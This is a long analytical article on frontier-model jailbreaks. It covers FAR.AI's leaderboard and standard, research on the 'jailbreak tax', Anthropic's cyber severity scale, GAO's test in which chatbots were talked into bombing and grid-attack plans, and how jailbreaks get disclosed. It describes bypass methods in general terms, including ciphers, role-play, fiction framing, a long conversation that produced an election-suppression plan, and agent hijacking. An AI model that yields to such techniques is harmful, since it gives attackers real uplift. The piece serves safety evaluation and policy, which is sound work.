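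The $14,200 figure is also hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's own formula, which depends on the cost of a request. FAR.AI gives the same figure for all four models wherever it found nothing, even though some cost more to test than others. It also gives the same figure for an attacker who skips the first check and tests every combination on 103 requests. For a model on which almost nothing passes the first check, skipping it should make the search about 13 times as expensive. The limit of 3 in 1,000 is sound for random combinations from this toolkit, but the dollar figure is at best a rough indication.

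FAR.AI's claim that costs varied "over a hundredfold" compares $14,200 with $58, which come from different calculations. If the second method is used for every model, the best-defended models outside biology are at least 69 to 139 times as expensive to break as Grok 4.5, and at least 24 to 46 times as expensive as Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. The gap could be much larger, since nobody knows how far above the limit the true cost lies.

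A more important limitation is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's refusals. These attacks cost much more to run, but FAR.AI acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the most robust models. The omission matters for GPT-5.5, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain, while the Institute's experts developed one in six hours.

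GPT-5.6 also had known universal jailbreaks before FAR.AI tested it. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's system card, reports that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing attacks, and didn't seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks the Institute reported.

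OpenAI published the system card on 9 July 2026, and FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI ran fixed attacks against the released product, while the Institute's experts could develop new ones. OpenAI may also have fixed weaknesses in between, but even then experts might still be able to find another attack.

OpenAI also says it used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The Institute's results suggest that even a search this large can't replace skilled people. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The Institute sometimes needed only hours, perhaps because its testers are unusually skilled and work closely with the developers.

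### What the developers replied

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said that FAR.AI's results don't give a full picture of how safe Gemini is, since some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He added that Google tests extensively for severe misuse and uses several layers of protection. Anthropic's spokesperson Michael Aciman said the findings reflected the company's sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment.

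Shah is right that the test wasn't comprehensive, but a more comprehensive one could only have found more jailbreaks in Gemini. His point about severity is stronger, since FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Even so, each of the 249 universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found in Gemini produced detailed, relevant answers to at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It would be surprising if none of those answers were useful.

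Anthropic's systems blocked all 360 plain requests before Fable 5 could answer, but FAR.AI didn't test how many harmless requests they also block. According to The Cognitive Revolution, when Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and switched him to a weaker model.

Google and OpenAI have released newer models since. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI evaluation company Gray Swan, lists a 5.7% chance that a single attempt will break the chemical safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4%. Neither percentage shows whether one method would work on most requests in the domain, so we can't tell from them whether universal jailbreaks for Google's models are still cheap to find.

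### The Minimal Standard

Developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare each new model with their previous one. There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI. FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard to provide a common minimum.

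Version 1.0 covers the same five domains and kinds of fixed attack as the test. It requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of these kinds can reliably yield practical help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 did not.

Passing the standard doesn't show that a model is secure, since the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and every other subject. Failing is more informative, because it means an attacker can break the model with methods that other companies already know how to stop. FAR.AI dates Anthropic's layered safeguards to May 2025 and OpenAI's to July 2025, so each company had been improving its safeguards for about a year by the time of the test. The test doesn't settle whether a company is at fault for lacking safeguards that its competitors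 have.

FAR.AI doesn't require any particular design, but it recommends several layers:

- monitoring the model's written reasoning as well as its answer;
- reading the model's internal signals for signs of harmful content;
- filtering requests and answers independently, taking account of earlier messages;
- training the model so that a user can't override the developer's instructions;
- testing against combinations of attacks, not just one at a time.

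Gleave would start with the first of these. In his experience, even a jailbroken model tends to reveal in its written reasoning the harmful thing it is about to do. He also warns that probes of a model's internal signals may add less protection than they seem to, because several defences that rely on the same signals can fail together.

A standard based on known attacks can encourage companies to block those attacks and little else. FAR.AI has tried to limit this by withholding some attacks and planning regular revisions. The standard also sets no limit on false refusals, which is a bigger problem because a company could pass by blocking whole subjects. A government that used the standard when buying AI products, as FAR.AI suggests, would need to test for false refusals separately.

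The standard also doesn't yet cover models whose weights anyone can download. According to Gleave, FAR.AI tests every leading model of this kind and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. He says FAR.AI left them out of the first version while it works out a fair standard for them. Until it does, the leaderboard omits the models that are easiest to misuse, and an attacker who can't break Fable 5 can download one of them instead.

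## Severity: what a jailbreak gives an attacker

The severity of a jailbreak depends on how hard it is to find and on what the answers let an attacker do that they couldn't do before. Someone who can download an equally capable model without working safeguards gains little by jailbreaking a protected one.

### Uplift

Uplift is what a model's answer adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools, such as search engines, textbooks, hacking software and models without safeguards. One way to write it is

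uplift = chance of success with the jailbroken model − chance of success without it.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of carrying out a crime without the jailbroken model and a 15% chance with it. The uplift is 5 percentage points. If a new free model then raises the chance without the jailbroken model to 14%, the uplift falls to 1 point, even though the jailbreak still works and produces the same answers.

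A model can also save an attacker time. Someone who would have succeeded anyway may be ready in a day instead of a month, which gives relatives or the police less chance to notice. To include this in the formula, one can compare the chances of success within a fixed period, such as a week.

Uplift also depends on the attacker's expertise. A clear explanation of basic chemistry might help a novice a lot and a chemist not at all, while a correction to one step of an advanced procedure might help only the chemist.

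The best way to measure uplift is to randomly assign some people to work with the model and others to work without it. Researchers can't do this with real attacks, so they have to use harmless tasks that require similar skills or ask experts to assess the answers, but most jailbreak tests do neither.

### The jailbreak tax

Jailbreaks have often made models less capable, as the disguises used against Claude Opus 4 did. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax:

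jailbreak tax = (accuracy without a jailbreak − accuracy with one) / accuracy without a jailbreak.

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly without a jailbreak and 60% with one, the tax is 25%.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues, all of whom work at Anthropic, tested whether the jailbreak tax is as high for stronger models. They trace the term to Nikolić and colleagues, who tested eight attacks on older models in 2025 and found taxes ranging from almost nothing to more than 90%.

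The new study, from May 2026, covered 28 jailbreaks and five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to the much more capable Opus 4.6. Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguised the text with a cipher, and the rest used methods such as role-play. Most of the 28 came from people experienced in attacking real products, including outsiders who had reported them to Anthropic for a reward and testers at the British and American government institutes. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mostly about biology. The questions were harmless, so the researchers could compare each model's accuracy with and without a jailbreak. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a patient attacker would.

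On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as it could. These losses were 20.4 and 7.1 percentage points, which implies that Haiku's average score fell from about 62% to 41% and Opus's from about 92% to 85%.

These percentages understate how much ability the models lost, because a model that guesses still gets some answers right. If every question had four options, guessing would score 25%. Haiku would then have lost about 56% of its score above that level, and Opus about 11%.

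Jailbreaks reduce the performance of stronger models less, partly because these models are better at reading disguised text. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and models that decoded a question successfully were much more likely to answer it correctly. Most of the jailbreaks that didn't use ciphers reduced performance by less than 10% for every model more capable than Haiku 4.5. A more capable model is therefore more useful to attackers, because it can understand more disguised questions and gives better answers to the ones it understands.

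Souly and colleagues found that many early jailbreaks produced answers too poor to help anyone. That is now a much less convincing defense for a company whose model is jailbroken. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak on all five benchmarks, and it came within a few points of an unjailbroken Opus 4.5 on four of them. An attacker who jailbreaks the newest model may therefore get roughly the full capability of the previous one. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop counting on jailbreaks to make a model less capable when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to release.

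An attack can get past Anthropic's current classifiers without making the models' answers much less accurate. On a small set of 25 harmful biology requests, one automated attack evaded the classifiers 92% to 100% of the time on the three protected models and reduced their accuracy by less than 5%. Attackers using other methods might still have to choose between evading the classifiers and getting good answers. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat the classifiers, and one cipher that often did reduced the models' accuracy by about a third.

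The reassurance is stronger for long, complicated jobs. Across all the models, the tax averaged 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary experiment on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. Serious attacks usually take many steps, so this result could matter more than the multiple-choice ones. But the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 didn't seem to weaken the model even on long hacking tasks, so the tax on long jobs probably depends heavily on the jailbreak.

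Zhu and colleagues studied only Claude models, and they had to assume that a jailbreak reduces performance on dangerous biology questions about as much as on harmless ones. Their finding is unwelcome to their employer, which makes it more credible than a finding that jailbreaks do little harm would have been.

A low tax doesn't necessarily mean high uplift. A jailbroken model that scores 85% gives an attacker very little if a model anyone can download scores 84%. If the best alternative scores 50%, the same jailbreak could be serious.

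### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks in July 2026, when it brought Fable 5 back after the US government order that had taken it offline. The company argued that developers and governments had no agreed way to discuss how serious a particular jailbreak was. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only hacking, and Anthropic uses it to score each jailbreak on four axes.

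| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing that other tools don't already offer | Work at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
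| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack | The user has to do most of the work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the jailbreak | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

The score for capability gain, also called uplift, depends on the quality of the output as well as its subject. If a jailbroken model reports 50 possible vulnerabilities and only two are real, an attacker needs expertise to tell which two, so the gain is smaller.

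Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different kinds of skill. If a jailbreak produced attacks as good as an expert hacker's, but only for someone very good at steering language models, it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines one of five levels:

- CJS-0: none, or "informational"
- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
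- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, the grader stops there and rates it CJS-0, however broad or easy to find it is.

The grader can raise the resulting level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The developer may have no way to fix the weakness soon. Or the jailbreak may be much more dangerous when combined with other known weaknesses.

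Adding the scores has some justification. The harm from a jailbreak depends roughly on how much each use helps, multiplied by how many uses there are and how many people can get the jailbreak. If each point on an axis stands for, say, a threefold increase, adding the points is equivalent to multiplying these quantities, because 3² × 3³ = 3⁵. But this works only if a point means about the same increase on every axis, which would be very hard to establish.

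A total score can also hide important differences. Suppose a jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponisation and 0 for discoverability, because a skilled tester used it to find one unknown flaw. Another scores 1, 2, 1 and 1, because it gives modest help with several tasks. Both total 5, but the first might put millions of computers at risk. The grader would have to use discretion to give it a higher level.

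### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a component that a great many programs use to record their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021. In the hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw.

If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool can, the jailbreak gives attackers a capability they could not otherwise have had, so Anthropic treats it as more severe. The same jailbreak today is CJS-0, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, which makes the capability gain zero.

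This is the right result for measuring the harm that one answer could do, but it is less useful for judging whether the safeguard works. Responsible testers often choose old flaws because finding them again can't hurt anyone. Such a test could score zero on the scale even if the same jailbreak would work on a flaw that nobody has found yet. A grader should therefore consider what else the jailbreak can unlock, not only what the tester chose to demonstrate. The breadth score is meant to reflect this, but it isn't used if the grader has already stopped at zero for capability gain.

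Jailbreaks of a company's models can also move down the severity scale without any improvement in its safeguards, if a competitor releases a poorly protected model that gives attackers the same help.

### Who does the grading

A developer has an interest in giving jailbreaks of its own models low scores. Anthropic asks researchers to submit possible Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, and reviews them itself. It wrote the scale with industry partners, using feedback from government, and has asked for outside criticism. But the draft does not provide for independent grading.

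The rule against lowering a level gives some protection, but only after the grader has chosen the four scores. Capability gain is the most important score and the hardest for an outsider to check, because it depends on both what the model produced and what every other available tool could have produced. A company can overestimate in good faith what other tools can do. If it published the four scores and its reasons for each, other experts could at least dispute them, and could test rival models without seeing the jailbreak.

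The discoverability score has a similar weakness. A jailbreak can score zero because a trusted researcher is keeping it confidential, even though an attacker may have found it independently. It makes sense for the score to reflect confidential reporting, which makes the jailbreak less likely to spread, but confidentiality offers little protection if the jailbreak was easy to find.

The scale would also need changes before it could be used for dangers other than hacking. Its top score for capability gain goes to expert-level output or substantial help for experts. That suits hacking, where a few skilled people can do enormous damage. For a bombing, help that lets a novice do what an expert already can might be the greater concern.

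### The GAO test: how it worked

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a test of this kind of help. The report is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November. Senator Maggie Hassan, who has since promised hearings on AI, had asked GAO to find out how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and the economy.

After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked the four most used AI platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. It tested each platform once, in spring 2026, without telling the companies. In the published results, GAO identifies the platforms only as A, B, C and D.

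GAO's investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI, according to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary that draws on the full report. They started with free accounts and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. They ended a test when the platform produced information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours if it didn't.

The investigators first tried prompts they had prepared from published sources, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised new prompts based on each chatbot's answers. This fits Franco's results for fixed and adaptive attacks on Claude.

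Each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. Each also refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got around these safeguards with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". GAO withheld the prompts and the dangerous details. Brinsa adds that one company suspended the investigators' account only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the conversations the day after testing, and GAO couldn't tell whether these deletions were safeguards or errors.

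GAO then checked the plans, which is unusual in tests of jailbreaks. Its investigators did research, visited locations and consulted experts, including a fire department's bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The experts confirmed that the plans for both scenarios could do damage, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

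GAO did not build a weapon or test every step, because of safety concerns and limited time. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that GAO's visits also revealed mistakes in what the chatbots had said about some of the locations. GAO called a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out, which is a lower standard than showing that the attack would succeed, since a real attacker might still make mistakes, lose their nerve or get caught.

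### What four tests can establish

One run on each platform is enough to show that its safeguards could fail, but not how often they fail or which company's are best. GAO tested two platforms on one scenario and two on the other, and didn't reveal which was which, so nobody can use the results to rank them. FedScoop reports that Anthropic objected to the comparison between models.

Four successes in four tests are some evidence about the group as a whole. If a tester had the same chance p of succeeding on each platform and the tests were independent, the chance of four successes would be p⁴, which is 5% when p is about 0.47. Under those assumptions, we can be 95% confident that a tester like GAO's would succeed at least 47% of the time. The assumptions are generous, since the platforms and scenarios differed, but it would be hard to dismiss the result as one lucky conversation.

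GAO's testers, however, differed from most people who might try this. The investigators pretended to know little about AI, but they were professionals who had prepared with published research. They also had time to keep trying and no reason to fear arrest. GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the user's experience and the subject.

Unlike Cisco and many other testers, GAO's investigators used the same products as ordinary customers, including whatever filters and account monitoring the companies had in place. A company therefore can't reply that its finished product would have been safer than the model GAO tested.

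### Was there any uplift?

In its report summary, GAO accepts that the information "wasn't new" but argues that the danger comes from how quickly the platforms turned it into viable plans, in hours instead of weeks or months. This is a claim about uplift because it compares how long an attacker would take with and without a chatbot.

All four tests used a chatbot, so there was no control group of people trying to make the same plans without one. The random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because GAO randomised only which scenario each platform received. An experienced investigator with a search engine might also have produced a viable plan in 12 hours, or might have needed a month.

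A proper comparison would need many more people. GAO could give the same task to two groups with similar skills, allow only one of them to use chatbots, and have experts assess the plans without knowing who wrote them. It might find that the chatbots saved a great deal of time, or that they mostly made the plans more polished. It could also find a large effect for novices and almost none for experts.

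GAO's claim is plausible even without this evidence. Finding information, choosing what is relevant and organising it into a plan take time, and chatbots are good at all three. They can also answer a novice's follow-up questions, which a web page can't. But the test can't support a figure nearly as precise as "weeks or months".

GAO's test had no control group, which makes it weaker evidence about uplift, but it is still strong evidence about safeguards. The companies meant their products to refuse help with planning terrorist attacks. The products refused at first, but the investigators then got the help anyway. That would be a failure of the safeguards even if the same information were available in a library.

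### How the companies replied

Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester could obtain harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, and said it took the finding seriously. But it said it couldn't verify GAO's findings, according to Mascaro. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies when they asked, but some may not have received everything they would need to repeat the test. If the investigators' prompts and the chatbots' full answers remain secret, outsiders have to trust GAO much as they have to trust a company that grades its own jailbreaks, although GAO has no product to sell.

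Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said their products had improved since. This may be true, but only another test could confirm it. Newer models aren't always safer, as Franco found with Fable 5.1.

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and concluded that three fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. GAO obtained what it considered enough information to plan an attack, even though the failure rate by OpenAI's count was below 1%, which would look excellent in a table of attack success rates.

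These results can be reconciled in several ways. The three bad responses may have contained the crucial information. OpenAI's policy may allow answers that GAO considered dangerous. Or the plan may have been spread over many answers, each acceptable on its own. If the last explanation is right, a safeguard that checks each answer separately can't solve the problem, however accurate it is.

One of the companies, which GAO's Kevin Walsh didn't name, made a similar point about more than 300 prompts. About a third of the model's answers were harmless, a third were refusals and a third steered the investigators towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that "those safeguards didn't work" because the investigators still got what they wanted, FedScoop reports. He is right about the result of the test, but the refusals may still have some value if they make less patient people give up. GAO's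 single run on each platform can't show how many would.

### Evidence from real attackers

Showing that a jailbreak contributed to a real attack requires knowing that the attacker used a model, got past a safeguard, and received answers that helped them do something they couldn't otherwise have done. The published cases usually provide good evidence only that the attacker used a model.

The authorities say that gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, according to ABC News. The suspect in a shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed plans for the attack with ChatGPT beforehand, according to an article on the House Homeland Security Committee's website. The article doesn't mention a jailbreak, and the Canadian case, in Tumbler Ridge, involved ban evasion instead. Mass shootings happened long before chatbots existed, so an attacker's use of a chatbot doesn't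 show that it made the attack possible or more deadly.

ABC News also reports a disclosure by Anthropic that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with the help of its model. This is evidence that people with extremely dangerous aims try to use chatbots. But a failed attempt can't show much uplift, and it doesn't alone establish whether the safeguards stopped them or the project was too difficult.

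The evidence is better for hacking, because investigators can sometimes examine the attacker's code. In June 2026, Google's head of threat intelligence told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) about criminals who had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Such an exploit can be valuable because no fix exists when it is first used. This was the only confirmed case of AI-assisted zero-day development that Google had observed by then. The witness also inferred that states had been doing similar work, which is weaker evidence than an observed attack.

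Even the confirmed case is evidence of AI misuse, but not necessarily of a jailbreak. The criminals might have used a model that didn't refuse, or asked for help that its developer allowed. To establish uplift, one would also need to know whether they could have found and exploited the flaw without AI. Anthropic's misuse report describes an espionage group that had Claude rebuild its malware, but uplift is uncertain there too. Experienced hackers can rewrite malware themselves, so Claude may have saved them time without giving them an ability they lacked.

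The small number of confirmed cases doesn't show that successful jailbreaks are rare among criminals. Developers hold most of the conversations that could prove misuse, but they can't report jailbreaks that their monitoring misses. If an attacker runs an open model on their own computer, the developer may have no record. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and may prefer those in which they stopped the attacker. Police who recover conversations from a suspect's devices can find cases that the companies missed, but usually only after an attack or an arrest.

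## Who tests from outside, and what they may publish

A developer usually knows more than anyone else about how often its safeguards fail. Outsiders can check what it says about them only if they have enough access to find the failures and enough freedom to report them. The two often conflict, because companies tend to give the most access to people who have agreed to keep their findings confidential.

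### Access, independence and freedom to publish

| Tester | Typical access | Possible bias | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited contractors | The model before release, sometimes with help from its developer | They may want to be invited back | Whatever the contract allows |
| Bounty hunters | Whatever product the company opens to them | The company decides who takes part and who gets paid | Usually none without the company's consent |
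| Government institutes | Internal safeguards and unprotected models | Governments want their own AI industries to succeed | Considerable, but they need the company's continued cooperation |
| Rival laboratories | The public product, or more by agreement | They gain from a competitor's failure | Considerable for public products |
| Uninvited academics and companies | The public product | They may want attention or sell security services | Considerable, but they risk bans and lawsuits |
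| Journalists | The public product | An alarming result makes a better story | Considerable |

One organisation can belong in several rows. FAR.AI tests models before release for many developers, but its July 2026 comparison covered products already on sale, and it published bad results for two large companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers.

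Rival laboratories have the skills to test each other's models and an obvious reason to exaggerate what they find. A report from Amazon, which makes the Nova models, played a part in the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026. A rival's motives are a reason to check its evidence carefully, but not to dismiss a jailbreak that works.

Journalists need no permission to publish. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the news site Transformer jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 through a long conversation. Claude wrote an 11-page plan for a social media campaign to discourage Americans from voting, including staffing needs and the chance of detection. Transformer published the article in October 2026, less than two weeks before the midterm elections, when it was most useful to readers. But the campaign would have cost millions of dollars, and anyone with that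 budget could hire people who already know how to run one, so Claude's help may have added little. Opus 4.6 was also no longer Anthropic's newest model.

Uninvited testers can publish too, but they may struggle to prove what they found. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it through prompts alone. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. In principle, the tester can settle such a dispute by showing that Fable 5 refuses the plain request but answers the disguised one, or the company can settle it by showing that Fable 5 allows the plain request anyway. But the best evidence may be the dangerous answer itself, which neither side should publish. In that case, someone both sides trust has to examine it privately.

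### What government testers saw in 2025

Government institutes have had the deepest access of any outside testers whose work is publicly known. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described about a year of work with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, the companies gave government researchers access to models, classifiers and training data.

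For tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August, OpenAI also gave the British institute:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released;
- versions of its models without guardrails;
- internal guidance on its safety policies;
- access to the models it uses for safety monitoring.

When a chatbot gives a poor answer to a jailbreak, a tester with only a chat window can't tell whether the jailbreak made the answer worse or the model lacked the knowledge to give a better one. A tester who also has a version without safeguards can ask it the same question and compare the answers. Testers with access to the monitoring models can also see which layer caught an attack and which missed it, so the company knows what to repair.

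The American researchers found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought existing protections made the flaws "useless". The researchers then combined the flaws with a known technique for hijacking agents and took over another user's agent about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

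This was closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak, because the user would have been the victim. But it is good evidence that a developer can badly underestimate a flaw in its own product, even when it isn't trying to hide anything. The engineers had assessed each weakness against the protections around it, while the researchers examined what several weaknesses could do together.

At Anthropic, the government researchers found several prompt injection attacks and a new universal jailbreak that evaded standard detection tools. CyberScoop reports that the jailbreak was serious enough for Anthropic to restructure its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching the flaw. Anthropic said it had learned that deeper access could help government testers make more sophisticated discoveries. It also said they have expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling that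 few private testers have.

The public learned these details from the two companies' blog posts, and the companies could decide what to mention and when. The posts show that the institutes found serious problems and that the companies responded, but not how many findings remain unresolved. The British institute also publishes its own research, but it didn't name the two systems in its comparison of 10 minutes and seven hours, so customers couldn't use the result to choose between products.

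The arrangement also depends on goodwill and politics. CyberScoop notes that both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and that some experts wondered whether the two governments were giving technical safeguards less priority to help their companies compete. The US government widened its testing agreements in May 2026, which gives government experts more to examine, but the public gains a check on the companies only if those experts can also report what they find.

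### How a finding reaches the developer

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually report it through a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for such reports. The company sets the rules, including which products and kinds of flaw count. Many bounties now require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the finder from discussing the work.

A good programme also offers safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules. Chatbot testers need this because trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that safe harbour may not clearly protect these testers, because developers often exclude jailbreaks from the security programmes that offer it.

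Safe harbour is harder to provide for chatbots than for most software. Closing accounts is one of the main defences against attackers, and a tester trying to get instructions for a weapon looks like an attacker. A company can't exempt everyone who claims to be doing research, since attackers would claim it too. It could register testers in advance and give them marked accounts, or promise to restore an account once its owner has reported a finding. The first option excludes people who find a jailbreak by accident, and the second still interrupts testers' work. But these difficulties don't justify suing someone who reported a flaw privately and did no harm with it.

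Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw to the developer, the two agree on a period for repair, and the finder publishes when that period ends. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can contact all of them. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has done this since 1988. It takes reports, works with the affected companies on repairs and publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress the finding indefinitely.

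The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has already handled jailbreaks in this way. Its advisory of 25 April 2025, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, describes two that worked on chatbots from several companies. One, called Inception, uses fiction as a false framing and affected Claude, among others. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity taken alone, noted that the companies had changed their services, and credited the researcher Dave Kuszmar. This process warned the companies and left a dated public record.

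A jailbreak fix is harder to confirm than most software fixes. A software company can release a numbered update that anyone can install and test, but a chatbot's developer can change the model or its classifiers at any time without telling users, and the chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a jailbreak worked on 30% of attempts before the repair, ten failures in a row would be fairly good evidence of a change, since they would otherwise happen only about 3% of the time (0.7^10). If it worked on 5% of attempts, ten failures would be almost no evidence, because they would have happened 60% of the time anyway. Ten failures with one wording also wouldn't show whether a slightly different wording still works.

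A group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released an open-source tool called FLARE-AI in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process, so a finder doesn't have to work out whom to contact at each company. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part. It also can't make a company act on the reports it delivers.

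### Three complaints about the current system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that many developers offer no official way to report jailbreaks, that existing programmes almost always require very restrictive NDAs, and that developers grade the severity of reports themselves, mostly against criteria they don't publish. Their account of each company's policy in August 2026 follows.

| Developer | Where to report a jailbreak | What the finder may publish |
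|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A bounty for accepted applicants | Nothing without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic: hacking with Fable 5 | An unpaid programme open to anyone | Findings, once the timing is agreed with Anthropic |
| OpenAI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A bounty for accepted applicants | Nothing without consent |
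| Google DeepMind | Feedback tools inside the product | No agreement restricts the finder |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | No agreement restricts the finder |
| Meta | No programme that accepts jailbreaks | No agreement restricts the finder |

The companies that do the most to invite reports also impose the strictest secrecy. OpenAI's bounty lets participants reach the right people at the company, but they then can't warn anyone else. Someone who jailbreaks Gemini has signed nothing and can publish, but has no good way to warn Google first. Coordinated disclosure is meant to let a researcher warn the developer and then publish, and neither arrangement does this.

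Anthropic's two programmes are the most revealing comparison, because the same company treats two dangers so differently. The hacking programme requires no NDA and explicitly lets people report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the programme after the US government intervened over Fable 5 and needed to show that it could handle reports. The timing supports this. Anthropic may also have copied the long tradition of disclosure in hacking, whereas people who study biological weapons have usually been much more cautious about publishing. Either way, the programme shows that a developer can accept reports on a dangerous subject without requiring permanent confidentiality.

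### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. This argument has some merit, because a bounty works best when each report leads to a specific repair, and a company could spend a lot of money on reports of many variations of a weakness it already knows about.

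Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. These methods probably work better on new jailbreaks that resemble the examples, so Google may be right about some weaknesses and wrong about others. But its argument fails even if every repair takes years, because a company can set a longer period before publication or pay less for duplicates while still accepting reports. It can often also take temporary measures, such as closing accounts that use the jailbreak.

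The product's reporting tools are a poor substitute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't find out what happened next. There is a separate form for illegal content, on which Google states that a submission doesn't guarantee any action. Both tools are for reporting individual answers and have no place to describe how a universal jailbreak works.

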